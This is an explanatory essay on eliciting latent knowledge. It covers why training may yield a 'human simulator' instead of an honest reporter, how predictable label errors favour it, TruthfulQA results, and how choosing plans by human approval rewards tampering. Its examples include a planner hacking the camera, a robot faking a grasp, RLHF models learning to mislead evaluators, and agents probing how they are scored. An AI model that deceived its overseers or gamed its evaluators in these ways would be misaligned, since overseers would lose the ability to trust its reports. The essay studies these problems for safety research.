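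A human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It runs them through a copy of the human net to infer what a person would believe, and answers from the result. An honest reporter instead fills in the human nodes with what a person should believe.

Christiano writes the difference in symbols in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let ω be the observations, *s* a history of the world in human terms, and *s*′ a history in the AI's terms. P and P′ are the human's and the AI's probabilities for those histories, and *c* is the map from the AI's descriptions to human ones. For a question *q*, the answers are:

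human simulator: Answer( *q*, P(*s* | ω) )

honest reporter: Answer( *q*, *c*( P′(*s*′ | ω) ) )

Both lines use the same function, *Answer*, to turn beliefs already in human terms into words, but only the honest reporter also needs *c*.

### The same training score

On the weak AI's plans, what people believe is what happened, so the two reporters give identical answers and have identical loss. Now suppose the strong AI finds a plan that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. It corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent to people, and the camera then shows a diamond whether or not there is one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" when the video is the same in both cases:

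| Predicted video | What happens | Human simulator | Honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond stays there | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond is gone | Yes | No |

The predictor and people can also differ in how likely they think an outcome is. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault intervenes, and the plan includes repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the neighbouring memory and eventually the camera, so it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a genuine rescue. People can see the repeated reading but don't know what it does, so they assign each possibility a 1% chance.

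If the video then shows the diamond safe, either event could explain it. If we ignore the small chance that both happened, the predictor's probabilities imply a 1 in 50 chance that a rescue is the explanation, so an honest reporter gives the diamond a 2% chance of being safe. A person would consider the two explanations equally likely, so a human simulator gives it a 50% chance.

Better-informed labellers would have caught this trick. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, allows for that. Its "human" net contains everything people understand after AI assistants have run experiments and found arguments for them, within a limited computing budget. A simulator of those people would report the memory trick if they had learned about it, but it would still miss anything the predictor had learned and they had not.

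### Counting bits

When two models score equally on D, the prior determines which one training produces. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip, because error-free labels don't favor an AI that tells the truth over one that says what the questioner believes. Christiano suspected that the two outcomes were not equally likely, and in 2021 he used invented numbers to illustrate how the odds could differ.

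Christiano's model receives video from the last few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who have seen what happened supply the labels. To predict well, the model needs a detailed world model, which he supposes takes a trillion bits to specify. This world model covers Alice and, if it is good enough, the labellers and the way their answers get into the training set.

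A human simulator then needs only a 1,000-bit instruction that points to those answers. An honest reporter needs rules for translating the world model into natural language. Christiano allows 10,000 bits for these rules because word meanings contain a lot of detail that no formula compresses.

| | World model (bits) | Way of answering (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
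| Honest reporter | 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,000 |

The world model cancels out, which leaves a difference of 9,000 bits, or odds of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 (about 10²⁷⁰⁹ to 1) in favour of the simulator. The labels in D cannot change these odds, because the two reporters disagree only on questions that people get wrong, and D contains only questions that people get right. Overcoming the difference would take about 1,360 questions that people get wrong, labelled with the right answers, if each label gave 6.6 bits, as for a husky on grass.

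The honest reporter is longer because it specifies the meaning of language a second time. The world model includes people who use words like "train" and "blackmail", so a model that can predict those people already contains most of what the words mean. Christiano's proposed fix is a model with two ways of answering, designed to exploit this duplication.

The argument assumes that the world model includes the labellers and that a short instruction is enough to pick out their answers. This is plausible for a model that predicts what people do, but less so for one that predicts protein shapes. The argument also assumes that translating the world model into human language takes long instructions. But the people in the world model already use language correctly most of the time, so an honest reporter might be much shorter if it could borrow its meanings from them. Christiano says it is unclear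 whether there is a compact way to do this without bringing back the faults of copying people.

The argument also requires training to favour shorter descriptions even when the difference is only 9,000 bits, about nine billionths of the total. An ideal Bayesian would respond to that difference whatever the total, but nobody has shown that gradient descent does. One reader objected that "spending bits" makes sense for a search through a list of programs but not for small adjustments to parameters. Christiano's version for neural networks uses the distance between the final parameters and the starting ones, which is a prior over parameter values. He told another reader that he was not committed to the simplicity prior being a good one. It seems right that pointing to a labeller already in the model takes a shorter description than writing a dictionary, but it is unknown how strongly this affects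 what a real network learns.

### Predictors with no people in them

Training could also favor the human simulator even if the AI doesn't already have a model of people. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano supposes that the AI has no other use for such a model, so the simulator has to include the human net. That net only has to be as large as human thinking requires, however sophisticated the predictor becomes, while the map *c* may grow without any obvious limit.

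Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter that must say how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, translating that into human concepts is fairly simple. The translation gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. When the predictor is small, though, an honest reporter is shorter than a simulator, because it needs only definitions of the concepts in the question, while the simulator needs the whole human net to answer anything. Limiting the reporter to a single question makes the honest one even shorter. On this account, the naive strategy should work less well as predictors become more complicated.

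They make the comparison exact in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain the changing counts with objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. An honest reporter needs a description of the cell pattern that makes up each object, and a pattern with twice as many cells needs a description twice as long. A simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the description of those rules grows more slowly with object size, so the simulator is shorter to describe when the objects are large enough. This assumes that the patterns can't be compressed, but a reporter might instead identify an object by its behaviour, as "the pattern that moves diagonally at this speed", and use a search to find the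 cells.

Christiano admitted that the argument "just doesn't feel that solid" and that *c* might be simple. He wanted more work on specific examples. But the Alignment Research Center made this version its main test case, partly because it needs fewer assumptions about what the predictor contains. If a training method only stops the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, the reporter could still build its own, and that could be simpler than translating.

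Christiano and colleagues evaluate training methods through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. They reject the method if the breaker finds one coherent failure, however unlikely that world is. They don't expect real models to consist of tidy Bayes nets, but they think it would be odd for a method to work on messy models and fail on tidy ones. That is a good reason to look for methods that pass the test. The test case is not a forecast, though, and it gives little evidence of how often the naive strategy would fail in practice.

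The Alignment Research Center also listed the features that make its hardest cases hard, and some of them are open to doubt. For example, the subtle tampering must have nothing in common with crude tampering that a person could recognise, and the early steps of subtle tampering must be useless for crude tampering. If real tampering methods overlap more than that, labels on the weak AI's crude attempts would give some information about the strong AI's subtle ones.

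### The cost of working out what a human would say

A rule that is short to state can be slow to carry out. The rules of chess fit on a page, but finding the best move can take a very long search. The human simulator may be like this. In the example with Alice, it first works out what will happen to her and then what a labeller would say about it. The honest reporter translates the result of the first step and can skip the second. Christiano noticed this early on, and thought that honesty would take a bit less computation if developers could arrange the training so that honest answers earned the best score.

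The same idea applies more strongly to the SmartVault. A simulator has to do inference across the human net to answer even one simple question, while an honest reporter may be able to look up something the predictor has already inferred. The larger the predictor, the more inference the reporter can reuse. A developer might therefore get an honest reporter by penalising computing time.

But translation takes time as well. In a net with 10¹³ nodes, almost any question might require the reporter to read a large number of them, which takes a long time even if each node takes very little work. Human inference may also be easy on the questions that come up in training. It is hard in some cases, such as working out what an encrypted message says, but the predictor can't decrypt the message either, so a question about its contents gives the honest reporter no advantage. The developer needs questions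 that are hard to answer from the video, easy to answer from the predictor's own nodes, and still possible to label. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone would construct such a data set, and they found this far more hopeful than the other approaches they had considered.

Sometimes a model can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can tell that people will think the diamond is safe, though it may not yet have worked out whether the robber will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could say at that point that the diamond is safe, without waiting to find out whether it will be stolen.

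Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to save computation. A standard network of fixed size does about the same amount of arithmetic on a given input whatever it has learned, although the simulator's extra step must fit within its limited number of layers. Developers could add a penalty for computing time, but Christiano doubts that they can replace a preference for the simplest model with a preference for the one that uses the least computation without making their models less capable. The simulator's extra computation does favour honesty, most strongly if developers design the training to make use of it.

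### What a model learns from human text

The SmartVault's predictor learns from video, but a language model is pretrained on human writing, which could make honest reporting much easier to learn. Wang and colleagues suspected that broad misbehaviour was easy for GPT-4o to learn because the model already had some representation of it. If a language model already represents the difference between saying what is true and saying what someone believes, the honest reporter may need only a pointer to what the model already represents, just as the simulator does, because much of the 10,000-bit dictionary would already be in the model.

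Pretraining also makes the human simulator easier to learn, since it trains the model to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. A model trained on thousands of mistaken accounts of an event can produce another. Training on human text therefore probably shrinks both numbers in Christiano's table, which removes a reason to expect the simulator but doesn't give a reason to expect honesty.

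It also matters whether the model reasons in the concepts it writes about. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that large language models mostly think in human concepts. They thought it equally possible that some of the models' thinking is alien and has no short explanation, and that such thinking will become more common as models overtake people. In that case, a model could answer fluently about mergers or diamonds while basing its own predictions on something else, and it would be hard to tell whether it was explaining its own view or predicting a human's.

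### Models that know too little about their labellers

A human simulator needs a good model of the labellers. A weak AI that tries to guess what they would say may do worse than one that describes the photograph, in which case training would favour the honest answer. Christiano agrees that simulating the labellers can score much worse in a weak model, but he expects it to score at least as well as honest reporting by the time models reach human level.

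This protection therefore has a limit that developers could pass without noticing. Yudkowsky describes an AI that understands only strawberries while its developers test it and later comes to understand the labeller's psychology, so tests on the earlier version would find no problem. Christiano considered ways to make the honest period extend itself. He found these generally brittle, but was a bit more hopeful about having each model help to check the behaviour of the next. He is sceptical of any approach that depends on a smart model not understanding its own situation.

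Current models already know something about how people score them. Hacker Opus, for example, behaved worse when researchers made its grader easy to see. This looks like an instrumental policy in Christiano's wide sense. But researchers mostly tested what the model would do, rather than whether it would report what it knew.

### Whether there is a real answer to report

One reader of Christiano's 2021 argument rejected its distinction between "real" and fake answers, writing that Christiano had offered no way to tell them apart and that, for philosophical reasons, "real" answers may not exist. In the reader's view, answers are only more or less useful for human purposes, so both kinds of model imitate people, one a little less directly than the other.

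Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, and this is enough to separate honest answers from imitations of what a person would say. In his example, someone enters a datacentre, takes control of the drives that hold the surveillance logs, and edits out every trace of the visit. A model then says that no one entered, and a person who checked the logs would say the same. Christiano calls the model's answer wrong, and if such answers play a part in a story about a disaster, he wants to find the training method that produced them.

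Christiano's argument needs only cases in which "No one entered" is the wrong answer, and the reader conceded that it is wrong if an intruder got in. The reader then raised a harder case, in which only an authorised employee went in and the owner is asking about a security breach. "No one entered" might be a reasonable answer there, since a reporter that took every question literally would be a poor one.

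Some questions also have no answer apart from a person's response, so the human simulator doesn't fail on them. Another reader gave the example "Is this good art?", where predicting the person's response may be the right thing to do.

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", which covers questions that people already understand and that anyone who could see what was happening could answer clearly. They do not formally define "knowledge". They count a failure only if the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, the model can predict how people use the words involved, and the model uses the fact it misreports to make its own predictions. The fake diamond case meets all four conditions.

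Christiano and colleagues also work through some borderline cases. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. It should still say that a chair is the one someone sat on a minute ago if nothing has happened to it, because people use "it's the same chair" to explain why it looks the same. If somebody swapped the chair for a careful copy, that explanation is false, whatever one thinks about the identity of objects. Outdated concepts are harder. People who blame disease on miasma, or bad air, might ask whether it was present at a party after which ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes if the guests caught a virus from each other and no if somebody poisoned them, though they admit that the boundaries are fuzzy.

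Honest answers in human terms can also leave things out. Christiano imagines an AI building tiny machines that people have no concept of and that could overpower people. When the AI translates its view of the world into human concepts, the description leaves out the machines, and people may appear to be in control when they aren't. He first thought this problem was severe, but later concluded that it was probably manageable, because events beyond human understanding do harm only through consequences that people can understand. For example, if the machines slowly biased people's decisions towards making paperclips, an honest reporter could still tell people about the paperclips.

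## How predictable mistakes in the labels favour copying the human

With perfect labels, only the prior distinguishes the honest reporter from the human simulator. But labellers make some predictable mistakes, and in those cases the simulator matches the label while the honest reporter doesn't. The simulator then fits D strictly better, so training can select it even under a prior that favours the honest reporter.

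In one of Christiano's examples, a labeller looks briefly into a room to count the chairs and misses one that is hidden from view. People who check the video more carefully also miss it and conclude that the label was correct. This mistake favours the simulator only if the model has information about the hidden chair and can predict that people will overlook it. If the model has missed the chair too, it would honestly report the same wrong number. If it has detected the chair but can't foresee the oversight, it would predict that people count the chair, so simulating them wouldn't help it match the label. Christiano therefore asks only that the labels contain no mistakes that the model can identify.

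### How many mistakes cancel a head start

Suppose developers have found a training method that gives the honest reporter a head start of 1,000 bits, or odds of about 10³⁰¹ to 1. Suppose also that each reporter gives probability 0.99 to the label it expects and 0.01 to the alternative. On correctly labelled questions the two score the same. Each predictable mistake sets the honest reporter back by about 6.6 bits, as each husky on grass did to the white-pixel rule. The number of mistakes that cancels its lead is

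1,000 / 6.63 ≈ 151

In a set of 10,000 labels, that is an error rate of about 1.5%. If the rate stays at 1.5% while the set grows, the honest reporter's position gets steadily worse:

| Labels in D | Predictable mistakes | Honest reporter's loss (bits) | Which reporter leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 99 | Honest reporter, by 901 bits |
| 10,000 | 150 | 994 | Honest reporter, by 6 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 9,944 | Human simulator, by 8,944 bits |
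| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 99,440 | Human simulator, by 98,440 bits |

Here, more data of the same kind makes the problem worse, as it did for the skin-lesion network that relied on ink marks, whereas more photos of huskies on snow left the odds unchanged. More careful labelling delays the point at which copying the human takes the lead, but doesn't prevent it. At an error rate of 0.1%, that point comes after about 151,000 labels.

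If 1.5% of the labels were wrong, the honest reporter could allow for this by giving each of its answers a probability of 0.985, without identifying which labels were wrong. Over 10,000 labels, this would remove only about 16 of the 994 bits. To remove the rest, it would have to predict which questions people get wrong and change its answers to match theirs, which would make it a human simulator.

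These figures describe an ideal Bayesian. With a real network, training might stop before the network learns the labellers' habits. Experiments that train strong models on weak models' labels measure how much of the error in those labels the strong models copy.

### Random slips

Now suppose the labellers know all the answers but press the wrong key 1.5% of the time, at random. Neither reporter can predict these slips, so both give the wrong label a probability of 0.01 and lose the same number of bits. The honest reporter keeps its 1,000-bit lead however many slips there are. Random slips slow learning, because each one is evidence against whichever rule is correct, but they give the simulator no advantage.

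Many mistakes are only partly predictable. Suppose one labeller in ten believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model can't tell who labelled which question. The simulator then does best by giving the mistaken label a probability of 0.1. It gains about 3.3 bits when the label is wrong and loses about 0.14 when it is right, for an average gain of 0.21 bits per question. Cancelling the lead takes about 4,800 such questions, about 480 of them with wrong labels, compared with 151 questions when the mistake is certain. Christiano and colleagues recommend using different people who might make different mistakes, and this calculation suggests one reason that would help. It would help much less with a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

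### Popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA

Language models offered an early test of the effect of predictable human mistakes, because their pretraining text contains so many of them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training text. They contrasted such answers with errors of ordinary incompetence, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123. A larger model that learns its training text better should make fewer arithmetic mistakes but more imitative ones.

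Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested an initial set on the largest GPT-3 and dropped most of the questions it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so even "No comment" counted.

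The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to be truthful. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for one graduate student, who answered 250 of them and could look things up online. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the student.

Larger models were generally less truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a model of the same family about a fiftieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. Some of the small models' truthfulness came from uninformative answers like this, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers.

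There is good evidence that many of the errors came from the misconceptions themselves rather than from wording that confused large models. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones on these new questions. Scores on automatic paraphrases of the original questions were about the same as on the originals.

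This result is weaker evidence that GPT-3 had the right answers but did not give them. Changing the prompt raised its truthfulness from about 20% to 58%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed, so the better prompt mostly led it to give noncommittal answers. Unlike the SmartVault's predictor, GPT-3 may often have had no better information than the people it copied.

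### What changed in newer models

The trend with size has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Lin, Chua and Evans reported that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human level, although nobody had measured a human score on the new version.

They attribute part of the change to post-training, the stage in which developers use human feedback and other methods to shape a pretrained model's behaviour. Models that had only been pretrained scored substantially below chat models of similar general ability. But the old trend had disappeared among the purely pretrained models too. The 2021 paper had anticipated something like this, suggesting that very large models would draw better inferences from sparse evidence and correct some popular errors, while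 still repeating falsehoods that are much more common in the training text than the truth.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for the turning point in 63 pretrained models from 16 families. Below about 3.5 billion parameters, better reasoning went with lower truthfulness, and above that size the two rose together. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Size alone can't explain the reversal, because GPT-3 was still getting less truthful at 175 billion parameters. The turning point also depended on the training data and the model's design. A Phi model with 1 billion parameters, trained on carefully selected data, behaved in this respect like a model ten times larger trained on web text. We would expect selected data to have this effect if the errors came from the training text.

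Some models still make many errors. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness of 61.1% on all 817 questions for a model trained to follow instructions. This score is far above GPT-3's 21% and well below the graduate student's 87%, though the scoring methods may differ.

These improvements are all on questions whose answers somebody already knew. Lin and colleagues supported each reference answer with a source such as a Wikipedia page, so developers can find the same misconceptions and train against them. The mistakes that matter most for the naive strategy are ones that no labeller has noticed, so developers can't correct them in the same way.

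### Whether the benchmark still measures imitation

A high score on TruthfulQA is now only weak evidence about imitation, because a model can get one in several other ways. The original multiple-choice version paired a correct answer with several wrong ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. Lin, Chua and Evans responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. Nearly all models did better on the new version, which suggests that they had not been relying much on cues in the answer options.

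The new version is also flawed, because an answer's wording helps predict whether it is correct. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) gave a simple classifier six facts about the wording of each answer, such as its length and number of negative words. Without the question, the classifier picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The word "nothing" appeared in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. This is natural for questions about misconceptions, since the truth is often that nothing happens, but a model could learn the pattern without learning any facts.

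Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on top of nine existing language models to recognise TruthfulQA's correct answers, which tend to have negative, cautious wording. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions where the false answer had that wording and the true one was a plain assertion. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B was right 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. When they trained it instead on 476 pairs from which they had removed most of the pattern, it was right 45.0% of the time. So the classifier had learned a predictable habit of the people who wrote the benchmark's labels.

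The cleaned set ranked 14 models in much the same order as the full one, so the flaw probably hasn't distorted comparisons between models much. Leaked questions may be a bigger problem. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA has contaminated models' training data. The controlled study of truthfulness methods found that one method appeared to gain 7.5 percentage points when its training data included TruthfulQA questions, but only 1 point without them. A low score still suggests a problem, but a high one could come from knowledge, post-training, familiarity with the questions or cues in the wording of the answers.

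### Habits of the people who supply the labels

Similar habits appear in other data sets. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Gururangan and colleagues on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models that saw only the second sentence got about 67% of the labels right, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. The people who wrote those sentences had evidently used different wording for different labels.

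Replacing human labellers with an AI system doesn't get rid of predictable error, because the data it produces can have patterns too, and they may be stronger. In HaluEval, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones written by a language model, the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues told them apart with 94.4% accuracy from the wording alone.

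People's ratings can also be biased towards answers they agree with. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken views, as a known side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It cites work that found the tendency even in theorem proving, where logic determines the right answer. If raters consistently prefer agreement, the model can predict this error like any other, and more ratings from the same people would reinforce it.

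### Judging only clear differences

In 2021 Christiano offered several ideas for coping with mistaken labels, though he did not consider them a finished proposal. One was to have the model produce two answers to a question instead of training it to reproduce people's answers. The pair would count only if a person was confident that one answer was better.

Christiano and colleagues proposed a simple loss, which is 1 if an answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative and 0 otherwise. Suppose a labeller always rounds the number of people in a crowd to the nearest ten. Under ordinary imitation, a reporter that gives the exact number is penalised whenever it differs from the rounded label, while a simulator learns to round and avoids the penalty. Under the new loss, the exact number gets a loss of 0, because nobody would call it clearly worse than the rounded one.

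Only confident mistakes now do harm. If people were unsure about nine in ten of their mistakes, and each of the others still reduced the 1,000-bit lead by 6.6 bits, the lead would last about ten times as long. But people hold many popular misconceptions confidently. A labeller who is sure that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would confidently reject the answer that nothing in particular happens. The method therefore helps most with careless or arbitrary labels and least with the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

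Probabilities also cause difficulty. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance is not clearly worse than one that gave it 90%, since unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues don't see this difficulty as fundamental. They suggest drawing many possible outcomes from the model and asking a definite question about each.

### Asking the model to explain people's mistakes

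Labellers who make confident mistakes need a reason to be less confident. A mistake favours the simulator only if the model understands how it came about, so Christiano proposes asking the model to explain it. For the room with the hidden chair, the model's explanation might be that a table blocks the camera's view of one corner. The labeller only has to find this plausible and decline to judge, even if they aren't convinced that there is a chair in the corner.

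Christiano and colleagues would train an AI critic to raise such doubts. They expect this to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both what happened and what people will say about it. Labellers could skip many questions, provided they judged enough of them and were almost never wrong on those. Getting a billion labels without a single error would require an error rate of about one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think careful people with a good critic could reach. The evidence from current models is modest. In the controlled study, having a model criticise its own answers raised its TruthfulQA score by 3.1 percentage points, and no other method the study tested on the full set had a statistically significant effect.

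The weak point is that a model could invent plausible stories about human error, such as a blocked camera when the view was clear. A labeller who can't check would have to treat the false story like a true one. Christiano concedes that training would not penalise such a model if its stories were plausible enough. He replies that training would not reward it either, so the outcome would depend on the prior, and he hopes that by then developers will have found a way to make the prior favour honesty.

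This is a reasonable division of labour, but the defence can only preserve an advantage that honesty already has. It could also fail because the standard for a plausible doubt is hard to set. A labeller who accepts every plausible doubt will judge very little, while one who starts dismissing doubts will sometimes dismiss a true one and penalise an honest answer. Setting the standard requires some idea of how often the model's stories are true, which nobody can measure on the hard questions.

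### Finding the bad labels afterwards

If mistakes are rare enough, developers might remove them after collecting the labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for labels that have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers questions where an honest reporter and a simulator would disagree. Developers could then discard those labels or recheck them much more carefully, which would take less effort than taking extreme care over every label.

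This works best if the prior already favours honesty and only a small number of labels push the model away from it. A simpler filter that dropped the labels to which the model assigned the lowest probability could backfire. With an honest reporter, it would tend to remove people's predictable mistakes. A human simulator would predict those mistakes, so the filter would keep them and remove the correct answers that an unusually careful labeller gave to a few difficult questions, which are the best labels in the set.

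Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from mistaken labels. In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, they are central for a powerful enough AI, because the best predictor of when someone presses the button will always take into account the person pressing it. Christiano and colleagues gave the problem a lower priority because they saw many promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, and thought the prior was more likely to be a fundamental obstacle. They also argued that we can't say how accurate the labels must be without knowing how large a lead a better training method could give to honesty. The 1,000 bits assumed above are such a lead, but in Christiano's illustration of the naive strategy, the honest reporter starts 9,000 bits behind.

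## How choosing plans by human approval turns wrong answers into harm

If the stock-buying AI wrongly tells its owner that no merger talks are going on, the owner is misinformed, but the trade doesn't change. A wrong answer like this can do more damage if the owner uses it to decide what the AI does next. An AI can propose many plans, and people can approve the ones that look good. The SmartVault AI chooses its actions this way, picking one plan from a list. Reinforcement learning from human ratings is similar, but it makes the approved kind of behaviour more likely instead of picking a single plan.

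### Searching a million plans

Suppose a planner generates a million candidate plans. Only 100 are good, and the judge approves all of them. The judge also wrongly approves 1% of the other 999,900, which comes to 9,999 bad plans. The share of approved plans that are bad is then

9,999 / (9,999 + 100) ≈ 99%

So the judge is right about 99% of the plans, yet a plan picked at random from the approved ones is almost certainly bad. Doctors run into the same arithmetic when they screen healthy people for a rare disease and most of the positive results are false. To get mostly good plans, the judge would have to be far more accurate:

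| Bad plans wrongly approved | Number approved | Share of approved plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9% |

A second judge with a 1% error rate would cut the number of bad approved plans to about 100 if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. If both are watching the same hacked camera, the second judge adds nothing. The result also depends on good plans being rare. If one plan in ten were good, only about 8% of the approved plans would be bad at the original error rate.

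The owner could try to reject the bad plans by asking the AI about each one. An honest reporter would say which plans end with the diamond gone. A human simulator would say the diamond is safe whenever people would believe that, so it would approve the same 9,999 bad plans as the judge, and the owner could then carry one out.

Developers would usually take the plan with the highest rating, not a random approved one. Whether that helps depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose each rating is the plan's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve. The top-rated plan out of a million will then be about 3.4 standard deviations better than the average plan, even though half of its apparent advantage is error. Choosing by an imperfect rating can therefore work very well. It fails when some plans cause errors much larger than any real difference in quality.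 A plan that takes over the camera does this, because the judge will see a perfect result whatever happens in the room. A wider search is more likely to find such a plan.

This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone, as long as some plans look better than they turn out. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano co-wrote, gives an early example of training on human judgements. The researchers repeatedly showed a person two video clips of a robot's behaviour and asked which was closer to the goal. They fitted a reward function to the person's choices and trained the robot to score well on it. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

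Another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Training starts from random movements, so the robot had presumably made one that happened to look like a grasp from that angle, and the evaluators' preference made that movement more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

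More capable agents can look into how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored.

### Why tests on a weak planner give no warning

A developer would naturally test the judge on a weaker planner first. Suppose this planner proposes 1,000 plans, all simple enough for people to follow. Again 100 are good, and the judge approves just one of the 900 bad ones. About 99% of the approved plans are good, so the developer concludes that the judge almost never approves a bad plan.

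The error rate depends on the plans as well as the judge, so a rate measured on a weak planner's plans may not hold for a stronger planner, whose plans come from a different distribution. In the SmartVault example from Christiano and colleagues, the weak AI tampers only in obvious ways. The judge rejects every such attempt, so more frequent tampering by the weak AI makes the oversight look more reliable.

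There might still be an intermediate stage in which the planner tampers fairly well and people catch it about half the time. This would give developers a real warning. But if they only rejected the plans they caught and kept searching or training, they would be selecting for the tampering they had missed. They would detect fewer attempts, and the tampering would seem to have stopped.

### Training a model to convince its judges

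In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to fool people in this way under ordinary training. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is usually impractical to have a person judge every attempt during training, so developers use a reward model, a program that predicts or imitates the person's judgement. The researchers compared how often answers were correct with how often people believed they were.

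In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

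| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, users' votes on a public chatbot-comparison site | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently after training and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators thought of, even when it was wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazier. When Wen and colleagues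 rewarded correctness directly, the models misled people far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems with the experiment. During training, the code for the reading task cut off each story so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't learn which answer was right and the reward model couldn't check it, so persuasiveness was the main thing training could reward.

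Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading set-ups with the full story, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy was barely better than guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators or rerun the other reading set-up or the programming task.

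Wen and colleagues defended their claim in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

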